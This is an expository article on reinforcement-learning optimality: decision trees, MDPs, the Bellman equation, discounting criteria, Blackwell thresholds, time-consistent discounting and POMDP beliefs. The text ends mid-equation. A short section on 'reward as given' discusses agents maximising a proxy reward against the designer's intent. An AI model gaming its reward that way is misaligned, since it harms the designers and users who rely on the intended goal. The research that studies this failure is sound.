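# Formal models of environments and the meaning of optimal behaviour for reward-maximising agents

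## The parts of a decision problem: histories, policies, environments and reward

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies how an agent can learn from experience to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays chess, or a controller that sets the temperature of a vat of bacteria. It receives a reward, which is a number, after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Control engineers study the same problem but speak of a "controller", a "plant" and "costs" instead of an agent, an environment and rewards. The usual standard of success comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. By this standard, the best way of acting is the one with the highest average total reward, where each possible outcome is weighted by its probability.

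An agent that meets this standard is optimal, but the word means little without a model of the agent's situation that specifies what it can observe, what might follow each action, and how rewards at different times combine into one score. Two reasonable models of the same situation can imply different best behaviours. In some models no behaviour is best, because for every behaviour there is a better one.

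### The loop between agent and environment

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a loop that runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a reward. The modeller chooses where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the calculation of its reward, even if the agent knows exactly how that calculation works.

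The symbols a, o and r stand for an action, an observation and a reward. A history h is the finite sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, written a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂ and so on. A trajectory τ is the sequence produced by one complete run.

An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability μ(o, r | h, a) of the next observation and reward for each history h and next action a. Its inner workings can be arbitrarily complicated, but only actions and observations pass between it and the agent, so *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats it simply as a device that samples the next observation. A policy π is the corresponding rule for the agent, giving the probability π(a | h) of each next action after each history. The two definitions have the same form, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) formally notes that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations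 turns every agent into an environment. In practice, they differ because the theorist holds the environment fixed and searches over policies.

The return G of a trajectory is the single number that its rewards add up to:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends and makes the agent prefer earlier rewards. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

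A policy and an environment together fix how probable each trajectory is. One multiplies the probabilities along the way, alternating between the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

P(τ) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁, r₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) · μ(o₂, r₂ | h₁, a₂) · …

The value of the policy is its expected return, the sum of P(τ) · G(τ) over all trajectories. One can also compute the policy's value from a given history by counting only the rewards that come after it.

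### A day's fishing

Take a skipper who makes two decisions a day. In the morning the boat goes "in" (to sheltered water near the shore) or "out" (to open sea). At noon the skipper sees whether the afternoon will be calm, which has probability 0.6, or stormy, which has probability 0.4, and chooses "in" or "out" again. Inshore fishing brings a reward of 3 in each half of the day whatever the weather, and a boat that starts inshore has too little daylight left to change its mind. A boat that goes out spends the morning sailing and earns 0. In the afternoon it earns 12 by staying out in calm weather and loses 12 by staying out in a storm, while coming in earns 2 either way. With γ = 1 the tree of possible days looks like this:

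```
start
├── in ───────────────────────── rewards 3, 3      return   6
└── out
    ├── calm (probability 0.6)
    │   ├── out ──────────────── rewards 0, 12     return  12
    │   └── in ───────────────── rewards 0, 2      return   2
    └── storm (probability 0.4)
        ├── out ──────────────── rewards 0, −12    return −12
        └── in ───────────────── rewards 0, 2      return   2
```

A policy is a plan for the whole tree, including what to do after each kind of weather. Excluding plans that choose at random, there are five policies with different results.

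| Policy | Returns and their probabilities | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inshore | 6 for certain | 6 |
| Go out; stay out if calm, come in if stormy | 12 (0.6), 2 (0.4) | 8 |
| Go out; stay out regardless | 12 (0.6), −12 (0.4) | 2.4 |
| Go out; come in regardless | 2 for certain | 2 |
| Go out; come in if calm, stay out if stormy | 2 (0.6), −12 (0.4) | −3.6 |

The weather plan, in the second row, is optimal, with an average return of 8. On any given day it returns either 12 or 2, and on four days in ten the skipper would have done better to stay inshore. "Optimal across possible futures" means that the plan has the highest average return over the futures it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. It may not do best in the future that actually occurs. Tossing a coin between plans does not raise the average, since a mixture of a plan worth 8 and a plan worth 6 is worth something in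 between.

Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* reaches the same answer by a shorter route, averaging wherever chance decides and maximising wherever the agent does. The calculation starts at the right-hand edge of the tree. The better afternoon choice is worth 12 in calm weather and 2 in a storm, and the probability-weighted average is 8, which is more than 6. This takes much less work than checking every policy, since with two actions, two observations and ten steps there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits, but only about a million full-length histories.

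In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) calls a policy optimal when it attains the highest possible value after every history. A policy that is only required to have the highest value at the start must choose well after the histories it can reach, but may choose badly after the others. Leike also lists conditions that guarantee an optimal policy exists in every environment: bounded rewards, finitely many actions and observations, and discount weights whose sum is finite.

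*Why wait?* (2026) contains a case outside those conditions. An agent holds a stock that grows by a factor A per step, and its reward equals the amount it consumes. The paper's solution is to consume everything now if γA is below 1 and never consume if γA is above 1. But an agent that never consumes gets no reward. When γA is above 1, no best policy exists, because whatever step the agent picks for consuming the stock, the next step would be better.

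### What has to be settled before "optimal" means anything

The weather plan was best only under six modelling choices, most of them implicit in the story. Changing any one of them can change which plan is best.

1. The skipper observes the weather at noon. If the weather stays hidden until evening, the best an offshore trip can offer is 2.4, and staying inshore becomes optimal.
2. The model admits one environment, in which calm has probability 0.6. In another, where calm has probability 0.3, the weather plan is worth only 5, so a skipper who cannot tell which is the true one needs some rule for weighing them.
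3. The skipper may follow any policy. One who must commit to both actions at dawn cannot use the weather plan and should stay inshore.
4. Rewards add up over the day without discount. Otherwise staying inshore is worth 3 + 3γ and the weather plan 8γ, so for any γ below 0.6 the certain morning catch wins.
5. The score is an average over futures. A skipper who ranks plans by their worst trajectory prefers a sure 6 to a plan that may return 2.
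6. The environment reacts only to actions. Suppose a fish dealer forecasts the skipper's plan the night before and, on expecting the weather plan, cuts the price so that a calm afternoon at sea is worth 6; that plan is then worth 4.4.

Every change here favours the inshore plan because the example has only two serious candidates. In a larger tree, each change could favour a different policy.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an instance of reinforcement learning as a triple of an environment, a performance measure and a set of permitted agents. The performance measure covers both how rewards are added over time and how possible futures are combined. The paper deliberately leaves this measure open, giving long-run average reward and expected discounted reward as two examples. Naming the set of permitted agents is less common. *Learning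 to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the usual notions of optimality depend only on the environment, whereas its own also depends on the class of policies. It also gives an example in which too low a discount factor favours a policy that finishes sooner but succeeds less often.

The set of possible environments is harder to handle. Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment from a given class, but acknowledges that this statement is deliberately vague. It does not specify how much reward to give up in one environment to gain more in another.

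*Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 35, entering certain cells gives −35, and 8% of moves are random. Intuitively, an agent indifferent to risk should take the shortest path, while a cautious one should take a longer route around the penalised cells. The two agents face the same map and rewards, and differ only in how they combine the possible futures into a score.

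The assumption that the environment reacts only to actions is the easiest to miss, because the notation builds it in. If μ takes only a history and an action as inputs, it cannot respond to the policy itself, so it cannot describe the fish dealer. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It is accurate for a program that plays chess or a video game, but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of the environment they act on. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which an environment assigns a distribution over outcomes to each whole policy. This definition covers the dealer but loses the step-by-step structure, so working backwards through the tree requires further argument.

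### Having the best policy and learning it

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) separates planning, which is computing the optimal policy with complete knowledge of the environment, from learning, which is coming to maximise reward by interacting with it. The skipper in the example knew the odds, but a skipper new to the coast does not and so has the learning problem. Going out for the first ten days and counting the calm afternoons may be a sensible way to start, but it is not the policy that someone who knew the odds would follow.

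A learning method is itself a policy in the sense defined above, because it maps histories to actions. Abel, Precup and colleagues treat "agent" and "policy" as the same thing. After each history, their "learning rule" selects a simpler policy to follow next, much as a training algorithm selects the next weights for a neural network. A learner can therefore be called optimal only relative to a stated standard. It will usually do worse than the best policy for the true environment, because that policy doesn't need to learn anything.

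Few agents reach the optimum, even with full knowledge of their environment. Sutton and Barto estimate that solving backgammon exactly, with its roughly 10²⁰ states, would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. The learning program TD-Gammon played with exceptional skill, though it may have chosen badly in a large share of possible positions, which never arise against experts. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to treating learning as a search that ends once the agent has found a solution, and would rather study agents that keep adapting. That is a fair complaint about research priorities, but to claim that an agent is improving, we still need to say what counts as better.

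### Reward as given, and reward as wanted

The formal model takes reward as the agent's objective, whether or not it is worth maximising, so a policy that maximises a foolish reward is still optimal. Sutton and Barto warn designers that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them at the cost of the game. If the boat's owner pays by weight but also wants fish next year, the weather plan still has a value of 8, however many young fish it lands. Whether a reward can express every goal is a separate problem.

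Marklund and colleagues model the gap with two reward functions, one for what the designer wants and a proxy that the agent maximises. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse by the designer's standard than an agent acting in ignorance. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the same three researchers describe one ordinary way the gap arises. People write their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the reward, so the agent is rewarded for means as if they were ends.

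A trained system may not pursue its reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward in deep reinforcement learning (the kind that trains neural networks) shapes the computations inside the network, and that the network need not come to value reward for its own sake. If this is right, results about reward-maximising agents apply to a trained network only to the extent that it behaves like one. Establishing this requires testing the network, since it cannot be inferred from the reward function used in training.

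## Fully observed environments and the ways of adding reward over time

The decision tree for the skipper's day was small enough to draw because it had only two decisions. A tree covering the thousands of decisions in a working life would be far too large to search, but most of its branches would lead back to the same few situations. The standard model of reinforcement learning therefore replaces the ever-growing history with a state.

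### States that make the rest of the past irrelevant

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a tuple (S, A, p, r, γ), where S is a set of states and A is a set of actions. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s, and γ is the discount factor. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) leaves γ out of the tuple because it compares several ways of adding up rewards in the same environment.

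The agent sees the current state, and that state has the Markov property: once the agent knows it, the earlier history adds nothing to its predictions. For every history h that ends in state s,

P(s′ | h, a) = p(s′ | s, a),

and the same holds for the next reward.

Whether the Markov property holds depends on what the modeller puts into the state. At noon, the weather and the boat's position together are enough to predict the skipper's afternoon, but the weather alone is not, because a boat that started inshore can no longer change its plan. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, use the example of a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings running. Tonight's reward depends on yesterday's dinner, so the state has to include it. Taking the whole history as the state makes any environment Markov, but then no state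 ever occurs twice, and the results below, which assume finitely many states, no longer apply.

Since the state contains everything relevant, the agent can use a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step to choose an action from the current state alone. Most of what follows uses a small MDP in which a skipper owns an old boat. Each week the skipper can fish for a reward of 1, stay idle for a reward of 0, or send the boat for a refit. The refit takes three weeks and gives no reward, but the refitted boat then earns 2 a week forever.

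```
old boat ── fish  (1) ──> old boat
old boat ── idle  (0) ──> old boat
old boat ── refit (0) ──> yard A ── (0) ──> yard B ── (0) ──> new boat
new boat ── fish  (2) ──> new boat
```

### The Bellman equation

Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. The return from s is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. By the Markov property, the best achievable continuation depends only on the next state s′, and its value is V*(s′). The agent therefore only has to choose its next action well:

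V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. There is one such equation for each state.

With γ = 0.9, the new boat's equation is V*(new) = 2 + 0.9 V*(new), so V*(new) = 20. Each week in the yard multiplies this by 0.9, so starting a refit is worth 0.9³ × 20 = 14.58. Fishing with the old boat for ever is worth 10, and fishing for one more week before refitting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 14.58 = 14.12. So V*(old) is 14.58 and the skipper should refit now.

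V* appears on both sides of the equation, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists or that there is only one. The usual proof treats the right-hand side as a procedure T that takes any table of guessed values, one per state, and returns a new table. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in every state. For each action, the expressions in brackets then differ by at most γd, because the rewards are the same and the guesses enter only through a probability-weighted average multiplied by γ. The maxima over actions therefore also differ by at most γd. This makes T a contraction, since it reduces the largest difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size. Applying T repeatedly makes every starting table converge to the same limit, which is the only solution. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds shrink any initial error at least a hundredfold.

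### Why one policy is best from every state

Given V*, choosing an action in each state that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation defines a deterministic stationary policy. The policy's value function satisfies the same equation with the maximum replaced by the chosen action, and so does V*. The contraction argument shows that this new equation has only one solution, so the policy's value is V*(s) from every state s.

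No other policy does better, even one that depends on the whole history or chooses actions at random. Over its first N steps it cannot beat N rounds of maximisation, and later rewards have weight at most γᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. Every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions therefore has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every state.

A single deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, because each state's value depends on the values of its successors with weights γp(s′ | s, a), which are never negative. Raising the value of one state therefore never lowers the value of the states that lead to it. This greatly reduces the search, because with k actions in each of n states there are only kⁿ such policies, however long the agent lives.

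The principle of optimality is the same idea applied to plans. A plan that is best at the start stays best at every later point it reaches. Suppose a plan reaches history h at step t with probability P(h) > 0, and some other continuation from h would be worth x more. Switching to that continuation would raise the value of the whole plan by γᵗ P(h) x, so the original plan was not the best. In the fishing example, staying out in a storm is worth 14 less than coming in, and storms come with probability 0.4. Coming in during storms therefore raises the plan's value by 5.6, from 2.4 to 8.

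This argument relies on the score being an expectation of a sum. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, replace the expected return E[G] with (1/λ) ln E[exp(λG)], where λ measures the agent's attitude to risk and a negative λ penalises uncertain returns. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, so the agent's attitude to risk matters less for them. In the paper's Bellman equation, the value of a state at risk parameter λ depends on the values of the next states at γλ. The best action in a state can therefore differ between the first step and the twentieth, so an optimal policy need not be stationary.

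### Five ways of adding up the same rewards

The discounted sum is one of several ways to turn a stream of rewards into a score. If γ = 1, both fishing and refitting earn an infinite total, so the sum cannot rank them.

A finite-horizon criterion adds the rewards up to a fixed last step. The agent works backwards from the end, using Vₖ₋₁ to compute Vₖ(s), the best total reward from state s with k steps left. The best action in a given state can depend on how much time remains. With k weeks left, the skipper earns 2(k − 3) by refitting immediately and k by fishing, so refitting is better only when k > 6. The state must include the number of weeks left for the optimal policy to be stationary again.

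Average reward, or gain, is the limit of the expected total reward over T steps divided by T, as T grows, so the rewards in any finite period don't affect it. Because gain is an expectation, the average in a single run may differ from it. Bias is the sum of the differences between each step's expected reward and the gain. It measures how much extra reward a policy collects, or misses, before it settles into its long-run average. If the running sum keeps oscillating, Boone and Tuynman take the limit of its averages. A policy is bias optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain.

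| Plan for the old boat | Weekly rewards | Total over 5 weeks | Value at γ = 0.7 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish for ever | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 | 3.33 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Idle one week, then fish | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 4 | 2.33 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| Refit now | 0, 0, 0, 2, … | 4 | 2.29 | 14.58 | 2 | −6 |
| Fish ten weeks, then refit | ten 1s, three 0s, then 2s | 5 | 3.30 | 11.60 | 2 | −16 |

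Fishing for ever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), and refitting now has a value of 2γ³/(1 − γ). Refitting is better when γ³ > 1/2, or γ above about 0.794. The optimal choice for the same boat therefore depends on how patient the skipper is.

Refitting has the higher gain, but gain doesn't determine when to refit. Fishing for ten weeks or ten thousand weeks first would leave the average at 2, so every finite delay counts as optimal. Fishing for ever also has the same gain as wasting a week and then fishing. Bias distinguishes the options in both cases, because it falls by 1 for the wasted week and by 1 for each week that the refit is delayed.

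Some plans tie on both gain and bias but differ in discounted value. Suppose an idle week lets the fish gather, so the skipper earns 0, then 2, then 1 every week after that. Compared with steady fishing, which earns 1 every week, this plan loses 1 in the first week and recovers it in the second, so both gain and bias are equal. But its discounted value is lower by 1 − γ for every γ below 1.

Blackwell optimality settles such cases. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some cutoff below 1, it is discount optimal for every γ between the cutoff and 1. By this standard, steady fishing beats both the plan with the wasted week and the plan with the double catch, and refitting now beats all three. Under this criterion, the distant future counts as much as possible while delay still matters.

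The criteria form a ladder. When γ is close to 1, one can expand a stationary policy's value in powers of 1 − γ:

V = gain/(1 − γ) + bias + c₁(1 − γ) + c₂(1 − γ)² + …

For the refit, the expansion begins 2/(1 − γ) − 6. As γ approaches 1, the gain term dominates, the bias breaks ties in gain, c₁ breaks ties in bias, and so on. *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) calls a policy d-sensitive optimal if no other policy does better when terms are compared in this order up to the power d of (1 − γ). Setting d = −1 compares only gain, and d = 0 adds bias. A Blackwell optimal policy is d-sensitive optimal for every d. It is a classical result that, in an MDP with n states, every (n − 2)-sensitive optimal policy is Blackwell optimal.

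David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. As Pitera and Stettner explain, the value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the value curves of two policies either coincide or cross only finitely often. Because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, there is a last crossing before γ = 1, and whichever policy is best after it stays best as γ approaches 1. This also guarantees that every finite MDP has an average-optimal policy. The contraction argument cannot show this, because at γ = 1 the procedure T no longer brings tables closer together.

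### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

The Blackwell threshold is the largest value of γ at which the set of best policies changes. In the boat example it is 0.794, so solving the discounted problem for any larger γ gives the Blackwell optimal policy. A general bound on the threshold would let one find such policies with ordinary discounted methods, though these methods need more computation as γ approaches 1.

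No bound can hold for all rewards. If the refitted boat earned 1.001 a week instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 0.794 to about 0.9997, and smaller improvements would push it as close to 1 as one likes. Researchers therefore assume that rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in absolute value, and that all transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. For deterministic environments, where M = 1, Gaubert and colleagues proved that the threshold is at most

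1 − 1/(24W · C(2n, n)),

where n is the number of states and C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. Their results also cover two-player games in which each state belongs to one player; an MDP is the one-player case.

In October 2026 the same three researchers and a new co-author improved on this. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, state the result in terms of an interest rate ρ, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so that a patient agent has a small ρ. If ρ is the rate at the threshold, then

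1/ρ ≤ 4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The boat model has n = 4, W = 2 and M = 1. The 2025 formula guarantees that any γ above about 0.9997 is enough, and the 2026 formula lowers this to 80/81, or about 0.988. Both are far above the true threshold of 0.794, because they have to cover every environment of the same size.

The proof turns the comparison of two policies into a question about a polynomial. Fishing and refitting are equally good when 2γ³ = 1. In terms of ρ this becomes

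1 − 3ρ − 3ρ² − ρ³ = 0.

Cauchy showed that a positive root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients is at least 1/(2H), where H is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Here H = 3, so ρ is at least 1/6; it is actually about 0.26. The general bound follows from limiting how large the coefficients can get. Earlier proofs compared every pair of policies, which led to polynomials of degree up to about 2n. Allamigeon and colleagues showed that comparing policies that differ in a single state is enough, which keeps the degree to n − 1 and the coefficients much smaller.

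In the worst case, the discount factor must be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an environment that works like a lottery (with the signs reversed here, since they minimise rather than maximise). At the start the agent can do nothing or buy a ticket for 2W − 1. A ticket wins only if n − 1 draws in a row succeed, each with probability 1/M, and the prize is a reward of 1 per step for ever. With seven states (n = 7), M = 10 and W = 1, a ticket costs 1 and wins one time in a million. The prize is worth roughly 1/ρ, so the ticket is worth buying only if ρ is below about one in a million. An agent with γ = 0.9999 would refuse it, while the Blackwell optimal policy buys tickets until it wins.

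The lottery matches the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ in the upper bound, so only the last factor, the number of combinations, is still open when transitions are random. Deterministic environments are less well understood. For fixed W, the best upper bound on 1/ρ grows roughly like exp(c√n log n), and in the hardest known examples 1/ρ grows like exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)), where the two constants c differ. The 2026 paper also repairs one of the 2025 bounds, whose proof applied a number-theory theorem without one of the conditions it requires.

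### Which of these criteria an agent can learn to satisfy

All this assumes that the agent knows p and r. An agent that has to estimate them faces another difficulty, because the stricter criteria depend on exact ties. Boone and Tuynman give an example with two policies. The first earns 2 per step in the long run, plus a little extra at the beginning. The second earns 2 + x per step, where x is an unknown number close to zero. The second policy is better if x is positive, and the first is better if x is zero or negative. When x is exactly zero, no finite amount of noisy data can rule out a tiny positive x.

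Estimating the environment and then computing its best policy fails when x = 0, because the estimate will keep landing slightly above zero, and each time the method will recommend the wrong policy. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats policies as tied at one level if they differ by less than a tolerance, and compares tied policies at the next level. The tolerance shrinks as t^(−1/4) with the number of steps t, slowly enough that noise doesn't break real ties, yet any real difference eventually exceeds it. Boone and Tuynman prove that, for gain, bias and every higher level up to Blackwell optimality, the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out the irreversible refit.

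Boone and Tuynman also ask when an algorithm can stop after finitely many steps and guarantee its answer with, say, 95% confidence. It can do so exactly when the environment has a single Bellman optimal policy, by which they mean a policy that satisfies the nested optimality equations for gain and bias. This condition is the same whichever level of optimality the agent is aiming for. When it holds, that policy is also the only Blackwell optimal policy, so the agent also meets the strictest criterion. Otherwise, the agent cannot certify even a gain-optimal policy.

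### Waiting for a better prize

With infinitely many states, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can take a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/(n + 1) after n steps (1/2 after one step, 2/3 after two, 3/4 after three). The state includes the number of steps so far, so there are infinitely many states. As with the growing stock in the previous section, without discounting, waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting for ever earns nothing. A policy's value can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. Rewards are bounded and there are only two actions, so the problem violates only one of Leike's conditions for an optimal policy to exist, that the discount weights have a finite sum.

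A discount factor below 1 restores a best policy. Waiting one more step raises the prize but also multiplies it by γ, so after n steps it is worth waiting again only if γ exceeds 1 − 1/(n + 1)². At γ = 0.9 the agent should stop after three steps, and at γ = 0.999 after 31. The best waiting time keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is best for all γ near 1, which means there is no Blackwell optimal policy. Average reward is useless here because a single prize averaged over an endless future is zero, so every policy ties, including the one that never takes the prize.

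Lattimore and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if the most reward that any policy can still expect to collect after step t goes to zero as t grows. Weights with a finite sum ensure this in every environment with bounded rewards. Without such weights, the environment itself has to give less and less reward. The condition must hold for all policies together, whereas an earlier version of the work, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), required only that the expected remaining reward go to zero for each policy separately. The waiting problem meets that weaker requirement, since every policy either takes the prize at some step or never does, yet it has no best policy.

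### Discounting without changes of mind

Under the principle of optimality, the best plan stays best as long as the agent keeps scoring it the same way. An agent whose weights on future rewards change over time may abandon its plan without learning anything new.

Lattimore and Hutter mention a common pattern in people's choices. Many would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at a delay of n weeks the weight 1/(1 + κn), can produce this reversal. Take κ = 1:

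| Choice | $20 | $50, three weeks later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years (156 weeks) ahead | 20/157 = 0.127 | 50/160 = 0.313 | $50 |
| Now | 20/1 = 20 | 50/4 = 12.5 | $20 |

The person plans to wait for the $50 but takes the $20 when the time comes. Geometric discounting, with weights γⁿ, never produces this reversal. Three years ahead, both amounts are multiplied by the same extra factor γ¹⁵⁶, so the choice depends only on whether 50γ³ exceeds 20, whenever the person makes it.

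In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind if weights depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents whose weights may also change with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, some positive constant c satisfies

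d(k, t) = c · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the relative weight the agent gives to rewards at two future dates must never change. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant is allowed, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. But suppose that at step 1 the agent values a reward at step 11 at 0.8 of the same reward at step 10, and that on reaching step 10 it values the later reward at only 0.6. If it can choose between a reward of 0.7 at step 10 and a reward of 1 at step 11, it will plan at step 1 to wait, but take the earlier reward when it reaches step 10. If weights depend only on delay, the condition requires each extra step of delay to reduce the weight by the same proportion, so the weights must be powers of some γ.

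If weights can depend on the date, many other schemes are also consistent. An agent can count all rewards equally up to a fixed last step and ignore the rest, or it can weight the reward at step t by t^(−β), with β above 1, which Lattimore and Hutter call power discounting. With β = 2, a reward at step 2 counts for a quarter of one at step 1, while a reward at step 101 counts for 98% of one at step 100. The agent grows more patient with age, but it never revises its plans because it expected this change from the start. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a Bellman equation for such date-based weights, in which the total remaining weight takes the role of γ.

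An agent that grows more patient can abandon its earlier plan if it revises the weights of its whole future. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents that discount geometrically at every step, but with a factor that changes between steps. If the skipper has γ = 0.7 this week and γ = 0.9 from next week on, the best plan under this week's γ is to fish for ever, which is worth 3.33. Next week the skipper will send the boat for a refit instead, although this is the worse choice under this week's γ.

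The waiting problem is an extreme case of such behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that counts only the current reward and the next one, with equal weight. At the first step it can take 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. Then it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because it always plans to take the reward at the next step, it waits for ever and earns nothing.

Mild inconsistency does much less damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, measured by its initial weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next. Rounding errors in γ are therefore harmless, and so is looking only a fixed number of steps ahead, as game-playing programs commonly do, if that number is large enough. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores everything 50 or more steps away loses at most about 0.05 out of a possible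 total of about 9.

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat its present and future selves as players in a game, each of whom controls one step. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, or take 1 and then choose between 3 at the second step and nothing more, or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. At the start, its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the three reward sequences are worth 8, 5 and 9, and it prefers the last. But at the second step its weights for the remaining two steps will be 3 and 1, so it will take the immediate 3. An agent that foresees this should take the 4 at the start, because that is worth 8 and taking the 1 would lead to the sequence worth 5.

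This reasoning leads to an equilibrium, a policy from which no single self wants to deviate given what the others do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists under the same conditions that guarantee an optimal policy, but there may be several, with different rewards. In the waiting problem, the agent that looks two steps ahead has exactly two equilibria, taking the prize at any odd-numbered step or taking it at any even-numbered step. One yields 1/2 and the other 2/3. The theory does not specify in general how the selves would settle on one equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter consider this a further reason to use consistent weights from the start.

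## Partially observed environments and acting on beliefs

Unlike the skipper with the old boat, who always knew which boat was in the harbour, a robot in a large office building may not know where it is, because corridors on different floors look alike and its wheels sometimes carry it too far. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, imagine such a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It could act as if it were on the more likely floor, or first spend time looking for a landmark. Choosing between these requires a model with a state that the agent cannot see.

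### Hidden states and the belief update

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and a rule O(o | s′, a) that gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The hidden state still has the Markov property, but the agent sees only o. Rewards can also carry information about the state. If the agent sees them, one can make them part of the observation, as Ivanov (2025) notes in *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory*. An MDP is the special case in which the observation identifies the state.

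Because one observation rarely identifies the state, the agent's past matters again. The belief state b summarises it: b(s) is the probability that the hidden state is s, given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over all states s. The sum predicts where the action leads, and O weights each prediction by how well it accounts for the observation. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

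Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four cells, numbered from west to east. The robot recognises the goal, cell 3, when it gets there, but the other cells look alike. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a robot that hits a wall stays where it is. The robot starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability and moves east. Before it looks, its probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. If it doesn't see the goal, it sets the third number to zero and divides the others by 0.667, which gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident that it is in cell 4, even though it saw the same thing after both moves.

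### Why the belief can replace the history

If an agent with belief b takes action a, its expected reward is Σ b(s) r(s, a). It can compute the probability of each observation o from b and a, and its next belief from b, a and o. None of these calculations requires the earlier history. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected rewards under every future plan, so the agent can treat them alike without losing expected reward.

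Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give a general test for such summaries. A summary of the history is enough for optimal action if it determines, for each action, the expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's next value. The belief passes this test, but the most probable state generally doesn't, because agents that are 51% and 99% sure of the same state can expect very different rewards from the same action.

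The belief thus has the Markov property, so beliefs can serve as the states of a new, fully observed MDP, the belief MDP. Its Bellman equation is

V*(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V*(b′) ],

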